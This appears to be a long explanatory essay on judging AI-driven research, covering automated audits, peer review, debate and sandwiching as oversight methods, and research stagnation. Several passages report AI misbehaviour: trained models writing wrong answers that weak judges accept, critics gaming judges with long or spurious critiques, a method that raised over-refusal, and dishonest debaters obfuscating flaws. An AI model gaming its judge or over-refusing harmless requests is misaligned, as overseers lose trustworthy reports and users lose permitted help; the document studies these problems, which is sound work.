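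The held-out scores also helped decide which methods went on to further tests, which makes them a less independent check, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They treat Petri, an automated audit, as the real final test in the main experiment. In Petri, an AI auditor invents a scenario and converses with the model being tested, and an AI judge grades the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The selected methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audit could miss some of the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the methods.

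For two kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the score ranking.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The score separated poor methods from decent ones but did little to distinguish decent methods from the best. On deception, the method near the bottom had a slightly positive score, yet it left the model more dishonest than no training did. With four methods per problem, small differences near the top would be hard to detect. These small models also may not have been able to become much safer.

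In another trial, agents could only pursue ideas that an AI judge found surprising. On sycophancy, this raised the winning score from 23% to 34%, but the new winner did worse in the audit than the old one and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41%, but the audit result was much better. In both cases, a researcher looking only at the score would have misjudged the effect of the change.

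### When a score is enough

A score can settle whether a method works if it measures something close to the real goal, the agents can't see the deciding test, and the result holds up elsewhere. Even the August experiment only partly met these conditions.

Its scores did not measure everything that people want from a model. The researchers ran the same three tests of general ability on the untrained models and on models trained with the winning methods. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop alone could have been chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were. The check would usually reject a method only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic nevertheless told the public that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". In a revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate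 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the researchers dropped "reliably" from the title and claimed only that the methods largely preserved general capability.

A submission can score well without meeting the goal, as happened in a longer run. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring submission reached 48, more than double the best accepted score of 21.6, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often than the original did. The researchers rejected it because they had expected this shortcut and had set up a check for it, but they would have missed a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

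How well a score reflects the goal also depends on how people want to use the research. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve machine-learning results on 25 tasks from eleven scientific fields. A separate agent scored their work on hidden data, and another looked for misconduct. The agents made measurable progress, mostly through better engineering rather than scientific reasoning. This hardly matters if the aim is an accurate weather forecast, but a scientist who wants to know why storms form would learn little from such improvements.

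Retesting elsewhere requires a test that the agents have not already optimised for. In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve results on Petri, the audit that produced both figures. A fairer comparison would use a different audit, preferably one that Claude does not run.

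Some problems have no score. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or very rare kind of misbehaviour may have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for the April experiment because it has a single objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

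## Who can judge research that no test settles?

When research has neither a proof to check nor a score to improve, someone has to judge it. Science mostly relies on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and advise an editor or conference chair whether to accept it. Reviewers consider the paper's soundness, novelty and importance, but they usually can't see the discarded runs that an audit of an agent's traces might expose.

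### How well do human reviewers agree?

Reviewers often disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS has twice tested this by having separate committees judge some of the same submissions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. A later analysis found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and how often other researchers cited them. This suggests that reviewers are poor at predicting which papers will matter. It doesn't show that they miss errors, because citations measure attention more than soundness.

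Some of this disagreement is useful. A statistician and a chemist may find different faults in the same paper, and an editor who reads both reviews learns of more faults than either reviewer found.

The growing number of papers makes careful review harder. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the conference's programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. Reviewer numbers therefore kept up with submissions, but at least two-thirds of the reviewers hadn't served on the previous year's committee. Verma notes that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid. Research agents could make the problem worse because they add papers without adding reviewers.

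### Ideas before and after the experiment

Experts also struggle to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel and exciting than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the AI ideas also led to better research. Forty-three researchers each received one randomly assigned idea, 19 from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew where the ideas came from.

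| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiment, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, this difference could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's score before the experiment was a poor predictor of its score afterwards.

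Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked, and also noticed missing baselines, unusual metrics and heavy computing requirements that the first group had rarely mentioned.

Some AI proposals were also too ambitious for anyone to complete in three months. Six of them included evaluation by people, often experts or native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions. The researchers also spent about 19 hours less on AI ideas than on human ones. This might have lowered the AI ideas' scores a little, though reviewers rated the two groups about equally on their code and their faithfulness to the original idea.

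All the ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current agents. But reviewers would probably still have the same difficulty, because a persuasive proposal can hide weaknesses that only appear when someone carries out the research. In this study, finding them took about a hundred hours per idea.

### How easily can authors fool an AI reviewer?

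AI reviewers are much faster. AAAI added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that met its submission rules, and the system wrote all the reviews in less than a day. But speed is little use if authors can manipulate the verdict, a weakness Ananya (2026) covered in the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

Baumann and colleagues tested a simple way to do this. They took 60 submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, and had a model rewrite each one in response to an AI review, without running new experiments. They tried all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Rewriting raised a paper's score by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about $0.25 per paper.

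Most of the changes were stylistic, such as added hedges and emphatic words like "robust". A clearer paper may deserve a slightly higher score, and it would be useful to know how human reviewers would have scored the two versions. But some rewritten papers also added interpretations that the experiments did not support, and giving those papers a higher score is a mistake.

The AI reviewers also gave higher scores than the human reviewers, with GPT averaging 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the humans. Verma found something similar when he asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 conference. He didn't tell the models how selective to be. Four of them accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions, but the comparison is fair only if the 137 papers were a typical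 sample.

An editor could correct for generous scores by requiring a higher score for acceptance, but this would not help if the scores ranked papers badly. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, while the AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. They also looked at real ICLR reviews, about 21% of which a detector had labelled as AI-generated. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected paper about 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. That comparison favours the human reviewers, because a typical paper had several human reviews and perhaps one from an AI, and an average of several scores is more reliable. People also make the acceptance decisions, so a reviewer who agrees with them may still be wrong.

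A more serious problem is that AI reviewers tend to make the same points. AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews were, and the models reused stock questions for very different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out because the reviewers have different biases. Three AI reviews may contain little more information than one, and an author who learns how to get good reviews from one AI reviewer can probably get them from the others.

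### Can models reject a flawed design?

Before running an experiment, a research agent should check whether the experiment can test its hypothesis. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this. They started with 35,209 ICLR submissions and kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed about soundness, leaving out papers with middling scores. A model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper and removed the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 458 flawed and 641 sound according to the reviewers' scores.

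Twelve models judged every proposal. With a standard prompt, they approved 74.0% of the flawed proposals on average. When Ho and colleagues then told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the models approved 19.9% of the flawed proposals but also rejected most of the sound ones.

| Reviewer | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Flawed share of all approved proposals |
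|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Average model, standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 37% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% | 23% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the average model helps little. An agent that ran every proposal would waste 42% of its experiments on flawed designs, and filtering with the standard prompt would reduce this only to 37%. The best models do better, but no single prompt suits them all. The strict prompt improved Claude Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal.

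The conference reviewers whose judgments supplied the labels had seen the results, so they may have marked down designs that looked reasonable in advance. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound.

People also disagree on some of these proposals. The published percentages imply that the conference reviewers marked down about 79% of the proposals the experts called unsound and approved about 80% of those the experts called sound. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 were 73% and 70%. Because the benchmark leaves out papers that reviewers disagreed on, an ordinary reviewer would probably match the experts less than 80% of the time. The best model may therefore not be far behind a typical human reviewer, although the average model is far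 behind.

Models can recognise obvious faults. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But in one test with subtler faults, an evaluator that looked up related papers still approved 65.7% of the flawed proposals, even with a high threshold for approval.

### Where AI review helps

The best evidence for AI review comes from using it alongside human reviewers. In a survey after the AAAI trial, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and contain technical errors of their own. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who responded said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.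 The survey doesn't show whether those changes were improvements.

A randomised trial at ICLR 2025 gave reviewers AI feedback on their reviews. It covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Such feedback can make a review clearer and more specific while leaving the verdict to a person. NeurIPS 2026 set up a more demanding experiment, in which some reviewers work unaided and others get one of two kinds of AI help. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, each reviewer had.

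AI review seems most useful for problems that a person can confirm quickly, such as an invented reference or an algebra mistake. Even then, false alarms take time to rule out, and Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates of up to 35% for tools that look for errors in papers. Novelty is harder for AI to judge. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviews focused too much on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews did.

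### Why detecting AI authorship doesn't help much

A journal with too many submissions can't judge which are sound by checking for AI-written papers, because knowing who wrote a paper doesn't establish whether it is sound. People make serious errors without using AI, and an AI-written proof can pass every check in Lean. Rewriting a paper, as Baumann and colleagues did, can make a detector classify it as AI-written without changing the experiment.

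Detecting AI use can enforce a rule about conduct. In 2026 ICML, another machine-learning conference, used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who relied on AI after agreeing not to. It flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. The rejections may have been a fair penalty, but they don't show that the papers were unsound or the flagged reviews mistaken.

Knowing that an agent did the research is still useful if it leads to better checks. A journal could then ask for the agent's full traces, for example, or look for mistakes that agents often make. A disclosure from the authors is more useful here than a guess from their prose, because a person may have done the whole study and used a chatbot only to improve the English.

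### One claim, two AIs and a judge

Scalable oversight is the attempt to help people judge AI work they couldn't assess unaided. One method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers hope each AI will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would otherwise miss.

The agent in Fei and colleagues' study judged a simple model better than a neural network at forecasting energy demand. Two AIs could debate whether this shows the simple model is better for the task, with a judge who knows little about forecasting.

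The first AI defends the claim by arguing that both models had the same data and the same test, and that the simple model made smaller errors. The second AI accepts those numbers but objects that the comparison was unfair because the network had barely trained. The first replies that the network completed its planned training.

The second AI points to the log, where the network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data instead of the usual 60% or more. The first AI can't deny this, but suppose it argues that these data are unusually noisy and no amount of training would help. The two sides can test that claim by training the network for longer. The second AI predicts that the network's score will rise well above 8%, and the first predicts that it won't.

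The judge asks for the longer run and looks at the score. If it rises to 55%, the original comparison was unfair and the claim loses its support. The judge did not have to know how to design a forecasting study or read all the code. (A new comparison could still favour the simple model, so the debate has refuted the evidence for the claim and not the claim itself.)

Debate could save a lot of work on larger questions. Suppose a conclusion depends on four claims, each of those depends on four more, and each of those on another four. A person working alone would have to check 4³ = 64 claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the critic picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge may need to check only one of them. If that claim is false, the conclusion loses its support.

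The saving depends on the critic being able to find the false claim and the judge being able to recognise that it is false. A dishonest debater may build an argument so convoluted that nobody can locate the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. A critic's failure to find a flaw is evidence for the conclusion only to the extent that the critic was capable and trying.

### Does debate make judges more accurate?

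In early experiments, debate helped judges answer questions about a story when only the debaters could read it, because the debaters could quote the relevant passages. Debate helped less consistently when the judges and debaters had the same information, which is closer to the position of a reviewer who has the whole paper but can't tell whether it is right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

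Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, where a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. People therefore seem to have benefited from hearing both sides.

The 57.6% result could be chance, since a coin toss would be right half the time and, with roughly 100 people per experiment, the margin of error is about ten points. The researchers aimed for about half the participants to start with the wrong general belief, but those in the debate group happened to start out less accurate, so they had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could also be chance. The most accurate human judgments, at 65.3%, came from a weighted combination of several judges' votes.

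Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. Adding AI judges did not reliably help either. In panels of copies of the same model, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong corrected its answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one AI proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference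 in the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the solution less often once they had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests testing for both conditions before relying on an AI critic. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

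Debate may do more good during training, when a model has a strong incentive to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

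Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. This matters in research without known answers, where developers couldn't tell when the model had started to get worse and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

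The critic can also learn to cheat. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they note that this could also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. A separate team that trained models in a similar way found that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

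### Two objections to debate and decomposition

All of these experiments used questions with a known right answer. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues doubt that debate and similar methods will work as well for fuzzy research questions. Many of these methods rely on decomposition, splitting a hard question into easier parts, having people judge the parts and combining their answers.

Their first objection is that some of the parts will still need judgment. In the forecasting debate, the judge could settle the dispute by training a network for longer. But a dispute about whether a new AI model is scheming might narrow to how relevant an experiment on a smaller model is. No quick experiment can settle that, and experts may disagree.

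Decomposition could still be worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. Better judges, clearer interfaces and structured discussion among experts might also help, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that these won't be enough.

The second objection is about combining the answers. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its parts, so one false part breaks the argument. A safety assessment combines probabilities instead, and the right way to combine them depends on whether the errors are correlated.

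Suppose a model is safe only if four claims are all true, and judges correctly give each a 90% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all true or all false, the chance is 90%. Correlation makes the conclusion more likely here, but it made the evidence much weaker in the ten-paper example. Judges could therefore assess every claim correctly and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance that the overall conclusion is true. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this problem satisfactorily.

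These objections do not rule out using debate on narrower questions. A debate could help a reviewer find an unfair baseline even if it could never produce a trustworthy estimate of the risk from a new model. Many faults in AI-written papers are narrow ones, like an unfair baseline.

### Testing the judges where the truth is known

Researchers can test an oversight method on questions that someone else can already answer. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts use AI help to judge questions that experts can judge without it. For example, people with no training in biology could judge whether a set of biology experiments supports the conclusions drawn from it. One group would work alone, one would have an AI adviser, and one would read a debate. Biologists would supply the correct answers.

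Researchers could score the result with the same kind of formula as performance gap recovered. If non-experts are right 55% of the time alone and 70% with a debate, and experts are right 85% of the time, debate has closed half the gap. A fair test should also include cases in which the AI argues for a wrong answer, because a method that works only with honest advisers would not protect people from mistaken or dishonest ones.

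This approach depends on the experts being right. In the SoundnessBench comparison, two groups of qualified people disagreed on a fifth of the proposals, even though the benchmark left out the most contested papers. On questions like these, non-experts whose answers differ from the experts' might not be wrong.

Researchers can also get answers from finished projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have memorised them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through such a project and comparing how well it continues the work with how well people did. They also suggest having non-experts tackle a solved problem with agents' help, using different team structures and review procedures, to see which teams reach the correct result most often.

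The supply of suitable projects is limited, because each new model's training data usually includes more recent papers. Using older models would make more projects suitable, but the test would then measure agents that developers no longer use. The agents would also have to work without open access to the web, where they might find the published paper. Published results can be wrong, so the best projects would be ones whose results other laboratories have since confirmed.

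Neither kind of test can show directly that people can supervise an AI that knows more than any expert, because nobody would have the answers. But a method that fails when experts have the answers is unlikely to work when they don't. To address correlated errors, Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can predict sets of related events. An agent might forecast whether each of several related experiments will succeed and whether they are likely to fail together.

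### Compressing a thousand papers into a few

Even good judges can't read everything that thousands of agents produce. One option is to have an agent select the most important papers, but then people have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent write a few new research papers that capture the findings of a large body of work. They call the result a compactification.

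To score how well an agent has compressed many papers into a few, a second agent reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the original ones. Suppose agents have written a thousand papers on weight averaging, and one agent compresses them into five. The second agent might have to predict whether averaging helped on small datasets, or what happened when half the labels were wrong. The more conclusions it predicts correctly, the higher the compression scores, and developers could train agents to improve this score.

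People could then check five papers in detail instead of skimming a thousand. They would also have fewer pieces of evidence to combine, so fewer hidden connections to worry about. Bowkis and colleagues only sketch the proposal and report no experiments with it.

The score would measure how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones, not whether the old ones were right. If all thousand papers used the same faulty test, an excellent compression would predict their faulty conclusions. People might find the fault more easily in five papers, but only if those papers described both the methods and the findings.

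The score could mislead in other ways. A second agent that already knows the field may predict many of the conclusions without reading anything, so researchers should subtract what it can guess unaided. An agent training to raise the score might also learn to write papers that are full of clues for another AI but hard for people to follow. Researchers could test for this by asking human readers to make the same predictions. They could also plant a known error in the original papers and see whether people who read only the compressed version can find it.

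## How can automated research be kept from getting stuck?

Crowding into one approach is harmful when a neglected approach has a fair chance of succeeding where the popular one fails. It does no harm when the popular approach is clearly the best. For example, once chemists had good evidence for oxygen, they had little to gain from studying phlogiston, the substance that earlier chemists thought burning materials gave off.

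### One hundred researchers and two programmes

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community should divide its researchers between rival approaches. Suppose 100 researchers, human or AI, want to solve one problem. If n of them work on a programme, it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − e^(−n/20)) for programme A and 0.4(1 − e^(−n/20)) for programme B. Each extra researcher raises a programme's chance of success by less than the one before, and even with unlimited researchers the chances would not exceed 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B.

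A is twice as promising, so researchers who simply pick the better programme will all choose A, and the chance of success is 0.79. Moving 20 of them to B lowers A's chance by less than one percentage point, because A already had nearly all the workers it could use, and gives B a 25% chance. If the programmes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.785)(1 − 0.253) ≈ 0.84.

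The best split, 68 to 32, gives almost 0.85. Moving 20 people would help as long as B's limit was above 0.07, well below the 0.4 assumed here.

The benefit depends on how the two programmes are related. For example, both would fail if they shared a false assumption. In the table, each programme's chance of success stays the same and only the connection between them changes.

| Connection between A and B | All 100 on A | 80 on A, 20 on B |
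|---|---|---|
| B always succeeds if A fails | 79.5% | 100% |
| Independent | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| Shared assumption, 90% likely to be true | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Shared assumption, 80% likely to be true | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| B succeeds only if A does | 79.5% | 78.5% |

In the fourth row, dividing the agents between the two programmes does slightly more harm than good. A fully staffed programme A rarely fails unless the assumption it shares with B is false, and then B fails too. Assigning agents to different methods therefore helps little if the methods all depend on the same doubtful idea.

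In his own calculation, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which makes dividing the work look better. With limits of 0.6 and 0.3 and the same diminishing returns, his formula gives a split of 57 of the 100 people on the better method and the rest on the other, which raises the chance of success from 60% to 83%.

Kitcher also argues that selfish researchers may divide themselves among research programmes better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and each researcher compares the programmes by dividing their chance of success by the number of people working on them. In the example with limits of 0.8 and 0.4, researchers would stop switching with about 72 on A and 28 on B, very close to the best split. Copies of one model that simply pick the most promising approach have no such reason to leave A. But a developer can assign them to programmes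 directly, like the "philosopher-monarch" Kitcher imagines running science. Unlike the monarch, who knows exactly how good each theory is, the developer has to guess.

Some research programmes achieve little until enough people work on them. A researcher who leaves their current programme to work on one of these alone accomplishes almost nothing, so a large community can stay stuck even if everyone would gain from dividing researchers between programmes differently. Kitcher's solution is for whole laboratories to switch together. However, a community too small to staff even one such programme properly should put everyone on the better one.

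### When everyone sees the same results

Fast communication can also make a community give up on an idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates this with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Interest in the idea revived only around 1980, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

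*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes and tests Zollman's model of how research gets stuck. Each doctor chooses between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, without knowing whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, doctors try their preferred treatment 1,000 times, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of their contacts. If an unlucky run turns everyone against the new treatment, nobody tests it again and the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman found that groups in which each doctor hears from only two others settle on the better treatment more often than groups in which each doctor hears from everyone.

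But Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage mostly disappears when the problem gets easier. With six doctors and a new treatment that works 51% of the time, it shrinks to about two percentage points, and at 53% it is gone. It also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the sparse network always found the better treatment and the fully connected one did so 99.1% of the time. The sparse network took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected one.

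They conclude that restricting communication is a poor general recommendation, since communities can usually do better by collecting more data or continuing to test the option that looks worse. In a related model whose members often try the less favoured option, full communication gave better results than sparse communication. They do think Zollman's broader point, that some temporary disagreement helps, holds across the models.

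In a world that keeps changing, the disagreement may have to last. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) gives one reason this is difficult. Fast communication lets everyone learn which action is currently best, so they all move towards it and too few experiment.

Delaying communication might be a compromise between constant sharing and isolation. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which people who always knew one another's answers explored too little. Groups that saw the answers only every third round seemed to get the benefits of both approaches, because members searched on their own but could still copy a good solution. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023) similarly suggests that temporarily limiting communication may be justified in high-stakes research. Developers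 could easily test this with agents, for example by releasing results on a shared forum once a day.

### How fields got stuck before AI

Competent people can work around a bad assumption for a long time, as physicists did with the aether, the supposed carrier of light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether by comparing the speed of light in different directions, and found no sign of the effect they expected. To explain this, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that moving objects shrink along their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. The Earth would shrink by about six centimetres.

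Other physicists realised that the shrinkage might make transparent materials split light into two rays. Lord Rayleigh looked for this in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904, and neither found it. Lorentz then extended his theory to account for these results. In 1905, Einstein's special relativity made the aether unnecessary. Adding more physicists to the aether programme might have produced better versions of Lorentz's theory, but those versions would all have kept the assumption that caused the trouble, which was the aether itself.

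Modern fields may also get stuck because they publish too much. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000.

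| Papers published in a field per year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |
| Highly disruptive papers | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The disruption measure depends on whether later papers cite a work without also citing the research it built on. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known papers and that new ideas crowd one another out before any can gain support. Research agents could make both problems worse by adding papers. They might also help, since an agent can read far more than a person, but not if it chooses what to read by citation count.

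The percentages in the table imply that larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers in total. A field with 1,000 papers would have about 88 and a field with 100,000 would have about 600, which is nearly seven times as many from a hundred times as many papers. The cause is also uncertain. Chu and Evans acknowledge that a young field may explore widely until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, then grow because of that success. The concentration would then be partly a sign of progress.

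### How to recognise stagnation

Lakatos judged a research programme by whether it predicts new facts or only explains away its failures. The theory of shrinking objects looks like a failure by this standard, since physicists looked for a new effect it implied and didn't find it. But in 1888, a year after Michelson and Morley's experiment, Heinrich Hertz produced the electromagnetic waves that James Clerk Maxwell had predicted. Physicists understood them as waves in the aether, so they counted as one of the aether programme's greatest successes. Someone applying Lakatos's test that year could reasonably have advised physicists to continue the programme.

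Recording agents' predictions can at least make the test more precise. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulate agents that score each theory on how well it predicted an observation before they adjusted it to fit. A theory that gave the result a low probability still gets a low score, even if it can explain the result afterwards.

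Suppose two programmes forecast five experiments, one after another. Programme A gives each result that actually occurs a probability of 0.2, and programme B gives it 0.7. B's probability is 3.5 times higher each time, so the record favours B by a factor of 3.5⁵, or about 525, even if A's supporters can explain all five results. Both programmes have to forecast the same experiments, because otherwise an agent could improve its record by choosing ones with obvious outcomes.

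The simulation also suggests why agents should keep a rival theory in mind. Its agents first see materials lose mass as they burn, which fits the phlogiston theory. Later the materials gain mass, which fits the oxygen theory. Agents that hold both theories go through a period of uncertainty and then switch to oxygen, while agents with only one adjust their estimate of the mass and get no sign that their explanation has failed. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend similarly argued that a theory's failures often become visible only when people compare it with a rival.

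In another run, half the agents measured only the gas that burning absorbs and half measured only the change in mass. When the agents shared only their predictions, the gas group kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen. But Hallgren and colleagues gave the agents both theories at the start, so the simulation doesn't show how an agent stuck on phlogiston could come up with the oxygen theory.

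Falling variety is easier to measure than the quality of predictions. Wen and colleagues measured it by calculating the entropy of their agents' methods. But variety also falls when a community learns something. The simulated agents stop disagreeing after they correctly switch to the oxygen theory, and their agreement would look the same if they had settled on the wrong theory. Falling variety would be a better warning sign when forecasts or held-out results have also stopped improving.

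### Models that know nothing after 1913

A more direct test is to train a model on texts up to a past date and see whether it can make later discoveries. Researchers have recently begun to build such models. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Training it cost about $1,440. It imitated the style of the period well, but it is small and its text was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

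Later models are larger. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several by how many bits they need to encode each byte of a text, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. TypewriterLM, with about 7 billion weights and a cut-off of 1913, needs 1.24 bits for text from before the cut-off and 1.60 for later text. Talkie-1930, with 13 billion weights and a cut-off of 1930, needs 1.14 and 1.61. A gap like this is expected if the models weren't trained on the later texts, though part of it could arise because those texts are harder to predict.

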